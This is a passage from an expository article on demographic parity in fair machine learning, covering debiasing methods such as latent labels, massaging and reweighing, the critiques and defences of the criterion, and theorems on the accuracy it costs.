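The remaining method is meant to reconstruct what the labels would have been without discrimination. It adds a latent (unrecorded) variable to the model to represent each person's unbiased label, on the assumption that someone changed some of these labels according to group. Calders and Verwer describe the aim as reverse engineering the original decisions.

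Since nobody can observe the hidden labels, the program fits the model by expectation maximization, a standard technique for missing data. It alternates between two steps:

1. Using the current model, it estimates the probability that each person's hidden label is positive, given their features, group and recorded label.
2. It treats those probabilities as fractional counts and re-estimates the model from them. Someone with a probability of 0.7 counts as 0.7 of a positive case and 0.3 of a negative one.

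Each round makes the recorded data at least as probable under the model as before, and the program stops when the improvement becomes negligible. It then predicts the hidden label rather than the recorded one for new applicants.

Of the three methods, the hidden-label method best fits the paper's premise. Adjusting the prior lifts whoever is nearest to the cut-off, while a hidden label could in principle identify the particular people whom past decision-makers treated unfairly.

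But the method assumes discrimination without testing for it. Suppose it is applied to the running example, with a hidden positive rate of 45% in both groups. If discrimination is assumed only to have helped Group A and hurt Group B, the model must treat 150 of Group A's positive labels as undeserved and 150 of Group B's negative labels as unjust. Every label in the example is correct, so the model would be wrong about all 300. Kamishima and Akaho (2011), in *Fairness-Aware Learning*, point out that labels alone can't reveal whether the labelling was unfair. They suggest that outside information is needed, such as a small set of fairly labelled cases or the share of labels that are unfair.

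A later version of the idea, in *Group Fairness by Probabilistic Modeling with Latent Fair Decisions* (2020), drops the naive Bayes assumption about the features but keeps a hidden fair decision that is independent of the sensitive attribute. It also assumes that the recorded label depends only on the hidden decision and the person's group, so two women with the same hidden label were equally likely to suffer discrimination, whatever job they applied for. Kamiran and Calders's employment bureau would violate this assumption, because its bias was specific to board positions.

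### Results on census data

Calders and Verwer tested all three methods on artificial and real data. A researcher using artificial data can generate unbiased labels, add discrimination, and then check predictions against the unbiased labels. In real data, the only labels available for measuring accuracy are ones that may reflect discrimination.

Kamishima and Akaho reran the two-model method on the same census data (16,281 records), using software that Verwer supplied. They compared the method with ordinary naive Bayes and with logistic regression, which bases its predictions on a weighted sum of the features.

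| Classifier | Accuracy | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes with sex | 82.2% | 0.332 |
| Naive Bayes without sex | 82.6% | 0.267 |
| Two-model method | 81.3% | −0.002 |
| Logistic regression with sex | 85.0% | 0.188 |
| Logistic regression without sex | 85.0% | −0.031 |

The two-model method removed the gap almost completely and was 0.9 percentage points less accurate than naive Bayes. Only about 24% of the people in the data have high incomes, so a program that answered "low" every time would be right about 76% of the time. Naive Bayes improves on that by about 6 points, and the two-model method loses roughly a seventh of that improvement. Kamishima and Akaho also measured how much information the predictions give about the recorded labels, and this fell by 22%. None of these figures shows whether the women who gained were the ones with high incomes.

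In the red-lining example, the gap grew from 0.19 in the labels to more than 0.3 in the predictions, and much of that increase is probably peculiar to naive Bayes. The table shows that logistic regression, trained on the same records with sex included, had a gap of 0.188, about the same as the labels. Marital status, family relationship and working hours overlap with one another and with sex, but naive Bayes treats each as independent evidence. The logistic regression result casts doubt on a common explanation, given by Kamishima and Akaho, that the increase comes mainly from the tendency of many classifiers to learn simple patterns that overlook small groups such as high-earning women.

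The last row is harder to believe. It implies that deleting sex from the inputs to logistic regression achieved near parity without losing accuracy, and Kamishima and Akaho do remark that this model showed almost no red-lining effect. But Kamiran and Calders's decision trees kept a gap of 16.7 points after the same deletion, on a larger sample from the same source. Their result is more plausible because the remaining inputs include "husband" and "wife", from which a model can infer sex.

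Researchers disagree about how good the two-model method is. Kamishima and colleagues said in 2017 that it was fairer than other classifiers, and gave a convincing reason. Many rival methods make the model's probabilities independent of sex, then use a cut-off to turn them into yes-or-no decisions, which can make the decisions depend on sex again. In their small simulated example, the label was independent of the sensitive attribute at every base rate from 0 to 1, but the final decisions were independent of it at only three base rates. Calders and Verwer's loop avoids this problem because it checks actual decisions on actual data. When Kamishima and colleagues changed two other methods to do the same, those methods became much fairer.

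Kamiran, Calders and Pechenizkiy, however, found that their own decision-tree methods achieved a better tradeoff between accuracy and parity than the discrimination-aware naive Bayes model. The two findings are compatible because the balancing loop is good at reaching parity, but naive Bayes itself is a weak classifier for these data, as the table's 3-point difference from logistic regression suggests. *Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems* (2023) lists one limitation of Calders and Verwer's method as working only with naive Bayes models.

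The choice of data also fits poorly with the paper's premise. The census labels record what people earned, not a biased official's decision about which women to mark as high earners. Kamiran, Calders and Pechenizkiy imagine a bank that uses the predictions to offer promotions to rich customers, and for that purpose the labels are accurate. The pay gap behind them may well be unjust, but equalising the predictions makes the bank wrong about who is rich. The census experiments are therefore weak evidence that parity can correct mistaken labels.

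### Massaging and reweighing

The Eindhoven group also developed methods that change the training data and then train any ordinary classifier on it. These methods use the sensitive attribute only to prepare the data, so they satisfy Kamiran and Calders's preference for leaving it out of the final decision.

Massaging changes some of the labels. Kamiran and Calders illustrate it with ten job applicants. A naive Bayes model trained on the original labels gives each applicant a score.

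| Sex | Ethnicity | Highest degree | Job type | Score | Original label | New label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | Native | High school | Board | 98% | + | + |
| M | Native | University | Board | 89% | + | + |
| M | Native | High school | Board | 98% | + | + |
| M | Non-native | High school | Healthcare | 69% | + | **−** |
| M | Non-native | University | Healthcare | 30% | − | − |
| F | Non-native | University | Education | 2% | − | − |
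| F | Native | High school | Education | 40% | − | **+** |
| F | Native | None | Healthcare | 76% | + | + |
| F | Non-native | University | Education | 2% | − | − |
| F | Native | High school | Board | 93% | + | + |

Four of the five men were accepted and two of the five women, a gap of 40 points. The number of pairs to relabel is

M = gap × (number of women) × (number of men) ÷ (total) = 0.4 × 5 × 5 ÷ 10 = 1.

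So the method promotes the rejected woman with the highest score, 40%, and demotes the accepted man with the lowest, 69%. Three people of each sex now have a positive label, and the total is still six. Choosing people near the boundary is meant to reduce accuracy as little as possible.

Massaging closed the gap between the sexes in this example but widened the gap between ethnic groups, which Kamiran and Calders don't mention. The promoted woman is native and the demoted man is not, so the number of native applicants with a positive label rose from five of six to all six, and the number of non-native applicants with one fell from one of four to none. The ethnic gap grew from 58 percentage points to 100. With ten people this is partly chance, but Kamiran, Calders and Pechenizkiy acknowledge the general danger, warning that removing discrimination by gender may introduce discrimination by age.

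In the running example, the formula gives 0.3 × 1,000 × 1,000 ÷ 2,000 = 150 pairs. Because the labels there are correct, massaging would give a false "bad risk" label to 150 people in Group A who would repay, and a false "good risk" label to 150 people in Group B who wouldn't. It would not relabel any qualified member of Group B, but a classifier trained on data with 300 false labels might rank some of those members lower.

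Reweighing leaves the labels alone and makes some cases count for more in training. The weight of a case with sensitive attribute s and label c is

W(s, c) = P(s) × P(c) ÷ P(s, c),

the share of such cases one would expect if sex and label were unrelated, divided by the share in the data. Half of the ten applicants are women and 60% of all applicants were accepted, so accepted women should make up 30% of the data. They make up 20%, which gives each of them a weight of 0.3 ÷ 0.2 = 1.5. Rejected women get 0.67, accepted men 0.75 and the one rejected man 2. After weighting, the acceptance rate is 60% for both sexes.

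For programs that can't use weights, Kamiran and Calders duplicate some cases and delete others until the proportions match. In one variant, preferential sampling, they duplicate and delete the cases nearest to the boundary. On the full census data, this cut a decision tree's gap from 16.5 points to 3.3 while accuracy fell from 86.1% to 84.3%. With a method that classifies people by their seven most similar neighbours, the gap fell from 17.9 points to 0.1.

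As the decision tree shows, balanced training data don't guarantee balanced decisions. The two-model method keeps adjusting until the gap in its decisions on the training data disappears, whereas massaging and reweighing change only the training data and make no adjustments after the classifier is trained. Kamiran and Calders also worked out theoretically how much accuracy must be lost to reduce the gap by a given amount.

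### Who introduced the criterion

Later researchers often cite Calders and Verwer's 2010 paper for demographic parity, but others had used it earlier, including members of their own group. In *Building classifiers with independency constraints*, Calders, Kamiran and Pechenizkiy (2009) had already sought an accurate model whose predictions are independent of a given binary attribute. They presented the paper, which introduced reweighing, at a workshop in Miami in December 2009. Kamiran and Calders introduced massaging in another 2009 paper, *Classifying without Discriminating*. The group's 2013 overview confirms that all three papers measured discrimination in the same way.

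Comparing selection rates was older still. Darlington considered a zero correlation between test scores and group in 1971, and US regulators have used the four-fifths rule since the 1970s. In data mining, Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini published a method for detecting discrimination in 2008. According to Kamishima and Akaho, one of the quantities that Pedreschi and colleagues considered was a group's chance of getting credit divided by the overall chance. The Eindhoven papers of 2009 turned a measure of past decisions into a condition that a newly trained classifier has to meet, and they have the best claim to being first in machine learning.

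Credit went elsewhere partly because of the names used for the measure. Kamishima and Akaho called the parity gap the "CV score", after Calders and Verwer, which tied it to the 2010 paper. Kamishima and colleagues kept the name in 2012 and 2017. The 2017 paper lists "statistical parity" separately, as part of a 2012 definition by Dwork and colleagues that also required treating similar people similarly. A reader tracing the measure is therefore likely to reach Calders and Verwer through the formula or Dwork through the term.

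The Eindhoven group used the terms "discrimination" and "independency". The name "demographic parity" was in use by 2017, when Yao and Huang, according to Allgood and colleagues, listed enforcing it as a baseline for fair recommendation systems. *Tuning Fairness by Balancing Target Labels* (2018) treated it as the established name for one of several notions of group fairness. Usage still varies, and the 2023 survey of bias mitigation methods lists the 2010 paper's fairness measure as "disparate impact", although in US law unequal rates are only the first step of a disparate impact claim.

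## The argument that demographic parity ignores who is qualified

The parity gap that Calders and Verwer set out to close does not depend on whether the people selected are qualified. By the end of 2011, two groups of researchers, one of which included Calders, had published objections to this measure.

### Equal rates with the wrong people

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, start from the principle that a classifier should treat similar individuals similarly. They assume a measure of distance d(x, y), specific to the task, between any two people. A bank's measure might place two applicants close together if they are about equally likely to repay. The classifier may use chance, so each applicant has some probability of approval, and in the simplest version two people's probabilities may differ by no more than the distance between them:

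|P(approve x) − P(approve y)| ≤ d(x, y)

If two applicants are 0.1 apart and one has a 70% chance of a loan, the other must have a chance between 60% and 80%.

Dwork and colleagues see some merit in demographic parity, because it depends only on results and so a lender can't evade it by using postcodes as a stand-in for race. But they give three examples that satisfy parity and are still "blatantly unfair" to individuals.

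**Reduced utility.** Suppose the most talented students in a minority go into engineering and the less talented into finance, while the majority does the reverse. An organisation that wants talented people but doesn't know about this difference recruits from finance at equal rates in both groups. It gets the best of the majority but unintentionally overlooks the best of the minority, because it ignores group membership.

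**Self-fulfilling prophecy.** An employer deliberately selects unqualified members of the minority, to build a case that choosing them is a waste of resources. A milder version apparently happens in real hiring. Auditors check that certain firms interview enough minority candidates, and the firms invite enough of them but take less care to invite the best. (Economists have modelled a related problem, in which equal-rate rules change people's incentives to become qualified.)

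In subset targeting, an advertiser shows an advertisement to the same share of both groups, but picks minority members who are likely to want the product and majority members who are not. A click then strongly suggests that the person belongs to the minority. More generally, parity for a group doesn't guarantee parity for the subgroups within it.

These examples prove that parity is not enough to make a classifier fair, but apart from the remark about interviews they are hypothetical and don't show how often these problems occur. Subset targeting is possible under any criterion that compares only group averages, including equal opportunity. The other two examples do depend on the missing label, since checking whether qualified people were being selected would expose both.

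### Careless selection and the perfect predictor

Five years later, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, reduced the argument to two objections. The first is that parity lets a decision-maker accept qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other, as long as the acceptance rates match. This can happen unintentionally when the training data contain few people from one of the groups.

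Suppose the lender in the running example knows a lot about Group A and almost nothing about Group B, and approves 450 people from each. In Group A it picks 450 people who will repay. In Group B it effectively chooses at random, so it picks about 135 who will repay and 315 who won't.

| | Approved | Approved and qualified | Share of qualified people approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 450 | 450 | 75% |
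| Group B | 450 | 135 | 45% |

Parity holds exactly, but 165 qualified members of Group B don't get a loan. The lender's records will also show that 70% of its Group B borrowers defaulted and none of its Group A borrowers did. A future manager might take this as a reason to stop lending to Group B.

The second objection is that demographic parity rules out even a perfect predictor when base rates differ between groups. Hardt and colleagues say such a predictor can hardly be discriminatory, since it matches the actual outcome. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (Yeom and Tschantz, 2021) gives the example of a model that predicts physical strength. If the model had to give men and women the same results, it could be too inaccurate to use.

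The two objections concern harm to different people. Careless selection harms qualified members of the disadvantaged group. Ruling out perfect prediction doesn't have to harm them, because a lender that can predict repayment perfectly can equalise its approval rates and still approve every qualified member of Group B. If it keeps its total at 900 loans, this harms the lender, 150 people in Group A who would have repaid, and perhaps 150 borrowers in Group B who take on debts they can't repay. If the disadvantaged group had the higher base rate, as in Google's university example, equalising the rates could mean rejecting some of its qualified members.

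Showing that parity makes a model less accurate does not by itself show that it hurts the people it is meant to protect. Critics often conflate the two claims. Ramnarayan (2018), in *Equalizing Financial Impact in Supervised Learning*, says that parity rules out a classifier that always predicts the true outcome, and that it may lead a classifier to give people decisions they don't deserve to balance the rates. *Shapley meets Rawls* (2026) raises the objection only in general terms, saying that groups with different levels of "merit" can end up with the same expected outcome.

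Hardt and colleagues proposed replacing demographic parity with equalized odds or its weaker form, equal opportunity. Both always allow a perfect predictor. They also change who is harmed by bad predictions. A lender that can't tell good borrowers from bad ones in Group B can't satisfy equalized odds by choosing carefully only in Group A, so it has a reason to collect better data about Group B.

Equal opportunity alone solves only part of the problem of careless selection. Suppose the lender again picks 450 people from Group B at random, but now approves only 270 people in Group A, all of them qualified. It has approved 45% of the qualified people in each group, so equal opportunity holds. Yet nobody it approved in Group A will default, while 70% of those it approved in Group B will. This violates equalized odds, because the lender has approved none of the unqualified people in Group A and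 45% of those in Group B. Still, unlike parity, equal opportunity guarantees qualified people in both groups the same chance of approval.

That guarantee is only as reliable as the label. Hardt and colleagues treat the label as the true outcome throughout, and most replies to them start by addressing that assumption.

### Explainable and unexplainable differences

The Eindhoven group had a different objection to its own criterion. In *Handling Conditional Discrimination* (2011), Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders argued that earlier methods, including two of their own, removed too much of the gap between groups. In the US census data, women worked an average of 36.4 hours a week and men 42.4. A program that gave both sexes the same average income would pay men less than women for the same hours. The paper called this reverse discrimination and proposed removing only the part of a gap that other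 attributes don't explain.

They illustrate the idea with a fictitious university that offers medicine and computer science. Medicine is harder to get into, and more women apply for it.

| | Women, medicine | Men, medicine | Women, computer science | Men, computer science | All women | All men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 800 | 200 | 200 | 800 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Accepted, first example | 20% | 20% | 40% | 40% | 24% | 36% |
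| Accepted, second example | 15% | 25% | 35% | 45% | 19% | 41% |

In the first example each programme treats men and women alike, and the whole 12-point gap comes from where they applied. The admissions at Berkeley in 1973 had the same pattern, with 44% of men and 35% of women admitted overall. In the second example both programmes favour men, and the gap is 22 points. To split it, Žliobaitė and colleagues:

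1. estimate the rate at which each programme would have accepted everyone without bias, by averaging its rates for men and women, which gives 20% for medicine and 40% for computer science;
2. apply those rates to the programmes people actually chose, so that 24% of women and 36% of men would get in, an explainable gap of 12 points;
3. subtract this from the total, which leaves 10 points of bad discrimination.

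As a formula, the explainable gap is the sum over programmes of

(share of men who apply there − share of women who apply there) × unbiased acceptance rate,

which here is (0.2 − 0.8) × 0.20 + (0.8 − 0.2) × 0.40 = 0.12.

The averaging in step 1 assumes that officials score each applicant fairly, then add a fixed bonus for men and subtract the same amount for women. If men and women in each programme are equally capable, the share of men the bonus lifts above the cutoff is about the same as the share of women the penalty pushes below it, so the unbiased rate is about halfway between the men's and women's actual rates.

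One could instead keep the number of places in each programme fixed. Medicine accepted 170 of its 1,000 applicants and computer science 430, so the unbiased rates would be 17% and 43%. The explainable part then rises to 15.6 points and the bad part falls to 6.4. Žliobaitė and colleagues reject this because medicine's rate is low partly as a result of bias against women, who are 80% of its applicants. A classifier that learned the 17% rate would continue the discrimination, which would look like a difference between programmes. This is a good argument, but averaging requires 30 more places in medicine, and Žliobaitė and colleagues concede that fixing the number of people accepted may be more reasonable for universities.

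The two aims require very different numbers of label changes. Massaging, the group's relabelling method, would have to change the labels of 110 women and 110 men to close the whole 22-point gap. The new version works within each programme and changes the labels of 50 women and 50 men.

The same arithmetic shows that demographic parity can also remove too little bias. If the biased acceptance rates of the second example stay the same, but 75% of women apply for computer science and 75% of men apply for medicine, then 30% of each group get in. The parity gap is zero, although both programmes accept women at a rate 10 percentage points lower than men's.

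A weak point of the revision is that someone must decide which attributes count as explanations. Žliobaitė and colleagues say there is "no objective truth" about this and leave it to the law or to experts in the field. The choice can determine the result. In the census data, family relationship explains a large part of the income gap between men and women, while race explains almost none. But family relationship largely reveals a person's sex, so accepting it as an explanation is close to accepting sex itself as one. Žliobaitė and colleagues also consider working hours a perfectly valid reason for different incomes, but someone who believes that women work fewer paid hours because they are left with most of the childcare may disagree.

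They also assume that past discrimination was based directly on sex and did not operate through the explanatory attribute. If the university had made medicine hard to enter because so many women wanted to study it, their calculation would count the resulting harm to women as explained.

The revision also does not consider qualifications, except by assumption. It is a form of conditional parity, so a medical school could satisfy it by accepting 20% of each sex and choosing the women at random. The method improves on plain parity when the explanatory attribute is well chosen, but it protects qualified women from careless selection no better than plain parity does.

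### When the labels are wrong

Defenders of parity reply that the critics assume the labels record the "actual outcome" correctly, when they may reflect past bias, as Calders and Verwer supposed. Imagine that 600 people in each of the lender's groups are qualified, but its records count only 300 of those in Group B. The labels are then the same as in the running example. A classifier that matches every label approves 600 people in Group A and 300 in Group B. It refuses half of the qualified people in Group B, but a check against the labels would show that it satisfies equal opportunity perfectly, and only the 30-point parity gap would indicate a problem.

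Bias can affect even a label like repayment. *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2020) repeats an example from Reuben Binns in which women have worse credit histories than men because lenders let men pay late. The records accurately show what happened, but they make women look less reliable than equally reliable men.

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, give a vocabulary for this dispute. They separate three things:

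- the construct space, which holds the qualities a decision-maker would like to judge, such as an applicant's grit;
- the observed space, which holds what it can measure, such as answers to a questionnaire about grit;
- the decision space, which holds the results, such as offers of a place.

Nobody can observe the construct space directly, so every claim about fairness rests on an assumption about it. One assumption is "what you see is what you get", meaning that the measurements reflect the qualities almost exactly. Friedler and colleagues show that a decision-maker can guarantee similar treatment for people with similar qualities only if this is true. The other assumption, which supports demographic parity, is "we're all equal", meaning that the groups have similar abilities for the task regardless of the measurements.

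Yeom and Tschantz say that a model amplifies disparity if the gap between groups in its decisions is larger than the gap in the quality that really matters. A model that satisfies parity can never do this, because the gap in its decisions is zero. If the groups are equal in that quality, every perfectly accurate model also satisfies parity, so the objection that parity forbids perfect prediction applies only when they are unequal. In that case, every model that satisfies parity makes some mistakes.

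They prove that equalized odds prevents amplification and allows perfect prediction when the labels are accurate. They also prove that a model with inaccurate labels can satisfy equalized odds and still amplify disparity, as the lender with the faulty records does. Their example is a court that wants to know who will commit another crime but has data only on who was arrested again. They cite evidence that police arrest Black Americans more often than White Americans for the same crime. A model that predicted arrests perfectly would then exaggerate any difference in offending.

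These results give critics and defenders a precise point to disagree about, but they answer only one of Hardt's two objections. Yeom and Tschantz themselves describe a model that shows why. Half of each group is qualified, and the model approves all the qualified people in one group and all the unqualified people in the other. The groups are equally qualified and parity holds, but the model is wrong about everyone in the second group. Even if "we're all equal" is true, a decision-maker needs some reason beyond parity to choose the qualified people.

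*Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?* approaches this from another direction.

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. This 2022 paper examines when a fairness measure remains useful after an engineer makes it a constraint. Demographic parity may lose much of its usefulness this way, as when firms interview enough minority candidates to satisfy it but not the best ones.

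### When the labels are right but the difference is unjust

A second defence of demographic parity applies even if the labels are accurate. In another version of Binns's example, women repay loans less often because more of them are single parents. A perfect predictor would reflect this difference, but the women didn't choose the social arrangements behind it.

Hertweck and colleagues build the case for parity from examples like this. Suppose two groups are born with the same potential to become good salespeople, but one has less money, so its members take odd jobs while members of the other do unpaid internships. By the time they apply for sales jobs, members of the poorer group really are less able on average. To describe such cases, Hertweck and colleagues add a stage before the construct space, the potential that people are born with. They call whatever turns equal potential into unequal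 ability "life's bias", and distinguish it from measurement bias, which makes equal abilities look unequal.

The next step in the argument is an analogy between biased measurement and poverty. It is unfair to disadvantage people because of a biased measurement, since they aren't responsible for it. They aren't responsible for being born poor either, so if a decision-maker should correct for the first, it should correct for the second. By this argument, parity is right if and only if groups have equal potential and either the measurements are biased or life's bias is unjust.

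People disagree about which causes of inequality are unjust. Luck egalitarians object to any inequality that people aren't responsible for. John Rawls allowed inequalities that reflect talent and motivation, provided that social class doesn't shape them and that the institutions producing them benefit the worst off as much as possible. Some philosophers hold that parents who read bedtime stories do nothing unjust, even if the habit gives their children an advantage and is more common in some cultures. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about a set of applicants and still disagree about parity.

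After building this rule, Hertweck and colleagues reject it as a general one. They give a counterexample in each direction.

In one example, all babies are equally likely to have a severe disorder, except that the risk rises if the mother breathes in pollution. Discrimination has forced one group to live near chemical factories, so its babies have the disorder more often. A treatment during pregnancy prevents the disorder but gives the child regular migraines. A perfect test would send a higher proportion of mothers from the polluted neighbourhoods for treatment, which violates demographic parity. But nobody could complain about the test, because every child who needs the treatment gets it and no other child suffers the side effects. Equalising the treatment rates would mean leaving a sick child untreated or giving a healthy one migraines.

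The example is a valid counterexample to the rule, but it may show little about jobs and loans. It works because the correct decision is best for everyone it affects. A salesperson who missed out on internships would usually still prefer to get the job, so they have grounds to complain if a perfect predictor rejects them. Lending falls between these two cases, because a loan that someone can't repay may leave them worse off. Hertweck and colleagues accept that the case is peculiar but reply that one counterexample is enough to refute a general rule.

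In the other example, an algorithm sends rescue drones to a flooded city and its suburbs. To save the most lives, it sends most of the drones to the crowded city. One group lives mainly in the city, and its members are ten times as likely to survive as members of the other group, who live mainly in the suburbs. No injustice led people to live where they do, and no measurement is biased. Still, everyone needs rescue equally, so Hertweck and colleagues argue that fairness calls for equal chances, which planners should balance against the number of lives saved.

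They admit that this example is less robust, and anyone who thinks rescuers should simply save as many people as possible will reject it. But it does show a case where the objection about qualifications has little force, because nobody is more or less qualified for rescue. The algorithm favours city residents because they are easier to reach in large numbers, not because they deserve rescue more.

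Räz (2021), in *Group Fairness*, defends parity more directly. After re-examining the arguments in the 2011 and 2016 papers, he calls the case against it "rather weak" and argues that parity has a distinctive role in thinking about fairness. He also discusses how to balance it with other considerations, so he isn't proposing it as the only test. The two earlier papers show that equal selection rates can coexist with serious unfairness, which is a good reason not to rely on parity alone but a weaker reason to ignore it.

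Ramnarayan is sympathetic to the historical argument that current base rates may be a poor guide to what is fair if past mistreatment explains why they differ. But forcing equal acceptance rates without enough information about individuals can still treat them unfairly. He would rather build the harm into a criterion that considers who is qualified. His version of equal opportunity for loans gives more weight to refusing a qualified poor applicant than a qualified rich one, because the poor applicant loses more.

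### Choosing the right people at equal rates

Dwork and colleagues had already looked for a way to combine parity with attention to individuals, which they called "fair affirmative action". In their example, a minority makes up 10% of the population, and a lender has a better offer for people with high credit scores and a worse one for everyone else. In a population of 1,000, 90 of the 100 minority members would see the worse offer, along with 90 of the 900 others.

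Treating similar people similarly permits this, and it leaves the minority exposed to a hostile lender, who could replace the worse offer with an insulting message. The message would drive away 90% of the minority and only 10% of everyone else, even though the lender treated people with similar scores identically. Adding parity to the similarity rule doesn't work well either. Nearly all the minority would need the same treatment as the majority's high scorers, and the majority's low scorers would need the same treatment as the minority. The lender would therefore show everyone the same mix of offers, whatever their credit score.

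Their solution relaxes the similarity rule between the groups but keeps it within each one. The program matches each minority member with members of the majority, keeping the matches as close as possible overall, and gives the minority member the average treatment of their matches. Selection rates are then equal or nearly equal. Because similar members of the minority still get similar treatment, a lender can't simply pick unqualified members over qualified ones.

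They connect a related approach, changing the distances, with one philosophy behind affirmative action. If unequal access to resources has kept people from developing their potential, the strongest members of the minority may be more like the strongest members of the majority than their records suggest.

This deals with careless selection better than parity alone, but it requires a trustworthy measure of who is similar to whom. Dwork and colleagues call justifying such a measure one of the most challenging parts of their framework, and Hardt and colleagues say one can be difficult to find. The original problem also returns in a new form, because a lender that knows too little about Group B to rank its members can't tell which of them are alike either.

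### What each side must show about the labels

A critic who says that parity penalizes an accurate model has to show that the label measures what matters and is about equally accurate in both groups. High accuracy on the labels is not evidence of this, since the lender with the faulty records has perfect accuracy. This is easier to show for repayment than for arrests or a manager's past hiring decisions.

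Someone who defends parity because the labels are biased has to show both that the labels understate the disadvantaged group's qualifications and that the groups are really about equally qualified. Suppose that each group has 1,000 people, and that 600 in Group A and 450 in Group B are qualified, but the records show 600 and 300. The records are unfair to 150 people in Group B. But if the lender approves 600 people from each group, at least 150 of those in Group B won't repay. Correcting the labels would reduce the gap from 30 points to 15, while parity requires a gap of zero. Yeom and Tschantz think most real cases are like this, with neither "we're all equal" nor "what you see is what you get" being true. They propose a test that can be adjusted for how biased the data are.

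A defender who relies on unjust causes can accept the labels as accurate. They need to show that the difference between groups comes from injustice, and that equal selection rates would benefit the people who suffered it. They also have to accept that some of those selected will be unqualified when the decision is made, even if they would have been qualified in a fairer society.

Labels alone can't show whether the labelling was fair, as Kamishima and Akaho pointed out, so most of the evidence has to come from elsewhere. Yeom and Tschantz therefore recommend treating a failed test as a reason to investigate, and they deliberately offer no algorithm for making a model pass. Forcing the rates to be equal would hide the cause of a gap, which might be a faulty learning algorithm, labels that don't match what matters, or a lack of useful information about applicants.

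## Theorems on the loss of accuracy

Demographic parity rules out a perfect predictor when base rates differ. In 2011, Kamiran and Calders worked out the smallest possible loss of accuracy, and later theorems deal with imperfect predictors, limited capacity and wrong labels. Accuracy here means the share of all decisions, both approvals and refusals, that match the label.

### Starting from a perfect classifier

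Kamiran and Calders begin with a classifier that is always right and ask how much accuracy it must lose to narrow the parity gap by a given amount. If the number of people selected stays the same, their Theorem 1 gives

accuracy lost = 2 × (share of people in Group A) × (share in Group B) × (reduction in the gap).

For the lender in the running example, this is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. The lender approves 450 people from each group instead of 600 from Group A and 300 from Group B. It refuses 150 people in Group A who would repay and approves 150 in Group B who wouldn't, which makes 300 errors in 2,000 decisions, or 15%.

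The formula comes from counting swaps. Each swap takes a loan from a qualified member of Group A and gives it to an unqualified member of Group B, which adds two errors. It also lowers one selection rate by 0.1 points and raises the other by the same amount, narrowing the gap by 0.2 points. Closing a 30-point gap therefore takes 150 swaps, the same as the number of pairs that massaging would relabel. No other method closes the gap with fewer errors, because if a rule refused a qualified member of Group B or approved an unqualified member of Group A, correcting that mistake could raise accuracy, narrow the gap or do both, even with the total held at 900.

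If the lender may change the total number of approvals, the loss of accuracy is the smaller group's share of applicants multiplied by the reduction in the gap. With groups of equal size, the loss is still 15%. If Group A instead has 1,800 applicants and Group B has 200, with the same base rates as before, the loss is 5.4% when the total is fixed but only 3% when it can rise. In the second case, the lender can keep its decisions for Group A and approve 60 unqualified people in Group B.

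### Imperfect classifiers and borderline cases

Real classifiers make mistakes, and some of the changes required for parity will correct them. Kamiran and Calders's Theorem 2 accounts for this by multiplying the loss by (2 × accuracy − 1). If a classifier is 80% accurate and has a 30-point gap, the loss is 0.6 × 15 = 9 points. About 240 of the 300 changed decisions go from right to wrong, and the other 60 go from wrong to right.

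This theorem assumes that every prediction is equally reliable and that the lender chooses at random which decisions to change among people with the same group and prediction. A lender with scores can lose much less accuracy by changing the decisions it is least sure about. Refusing someone with a 51% chance of repaying adds 0.51 expected errors and removes 0.49, a net increase of 0.02. Refusing someone with a 90% chance gives a net increase of 0.8.

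Suppose the lender's scores are accurate probabilities, spread evenly from 0.2 to 1 in Group A and from 0 to 0.6 in Group B. The base rates are still 60% and 30%. With a cut-off of 0.5 for everyone, the lender approves 625 people in Group A and 167 in Group B, and is right 71% of the time. To reach parity with the same number of loans, it has to approve 396 people in each group.

| Accuracy lost | Half the gap closed | Whole gap closed |
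|---|---|---|
| Changing decisions at random | 5.7 points | 11.5 points |
| Changing borderline decisions | 0.9 points | 3.7 points |

When the lender closes the gap by changing borderline decisions, closing the first half reduces accuracy much less than closing the second, because the lender soon runs out of applicants it is unsure about. Kamiran and Calders expected such a curve and found one in census data, but did not derive a formula for it. They also pointed out that the rules that lose the least accuracy use each applicant's group, which they wanted to avoid. A group-blind classifier has less information, so it can approach these results but not beat them.

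### A lower bound for every method

*Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) proves a lower bound on any classifier's error rate in each group. A group's selection rate minus its base rate equals the share of its members wrongly approved minus the share wrongly refused. The group's error rate is the sum of those two shares, so it is at least as large as the difference between the selection rate and the base rate.

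Under parity, both groups have the same selection rate, s. In the running example:

- Group A's error rate is at least |0.6 − s|.
- Group B's error rate is at least |s − 0.3|.

Wherever s lies, its distances from 0.6 and 0.3 add up to at least 0.3. In general,

error rate in A + error rate in B ≥ difference in base rates.

Approving 450 people from each group meets the bound exactly, with an error rate of 15% in both groups. Approving 600 from each also meets it exactly, with error rates of 0% and 30%. At least one group must have an error rate of at least half the difference in base rates. If the lender tolerates some parity gap, the bound on the sum of the two error rates falls by the size of that gap, so a 10-point gap lowers it from 30 points to 20.

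The bound adds the two groups' error rates without weighting them by group size, so it can show harm that is hard to see in overall accuracy. The lender with 200 applicants in Group B lost only 3% of its accuracy, but all the errors were in that group, where the error rate was 30%.

The bound sets a minimum for total error, but it is a poor guide to how much error parity adds to an imperfect classifier. With a single cut-off, the lender with evenly spread scores had error rates of 29% and 28%. Their sum is already far above the 30% minimum, so the bound would allow parity with no loss of accuracy, yet parity lowered that lender's accuracy by 3.7 points.

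Zhao and Gordon also give a more encouraging result for methods that transform the features so that a classifier can't tell the groups apart. The two groups' error rates will then be close if the features predict the label well and the same rule works for both groups. But if all these conditions held perfectly, the groups would have equal base rates, and parity would not reduce accuracy anyway.

### The best rule that satisfies parity

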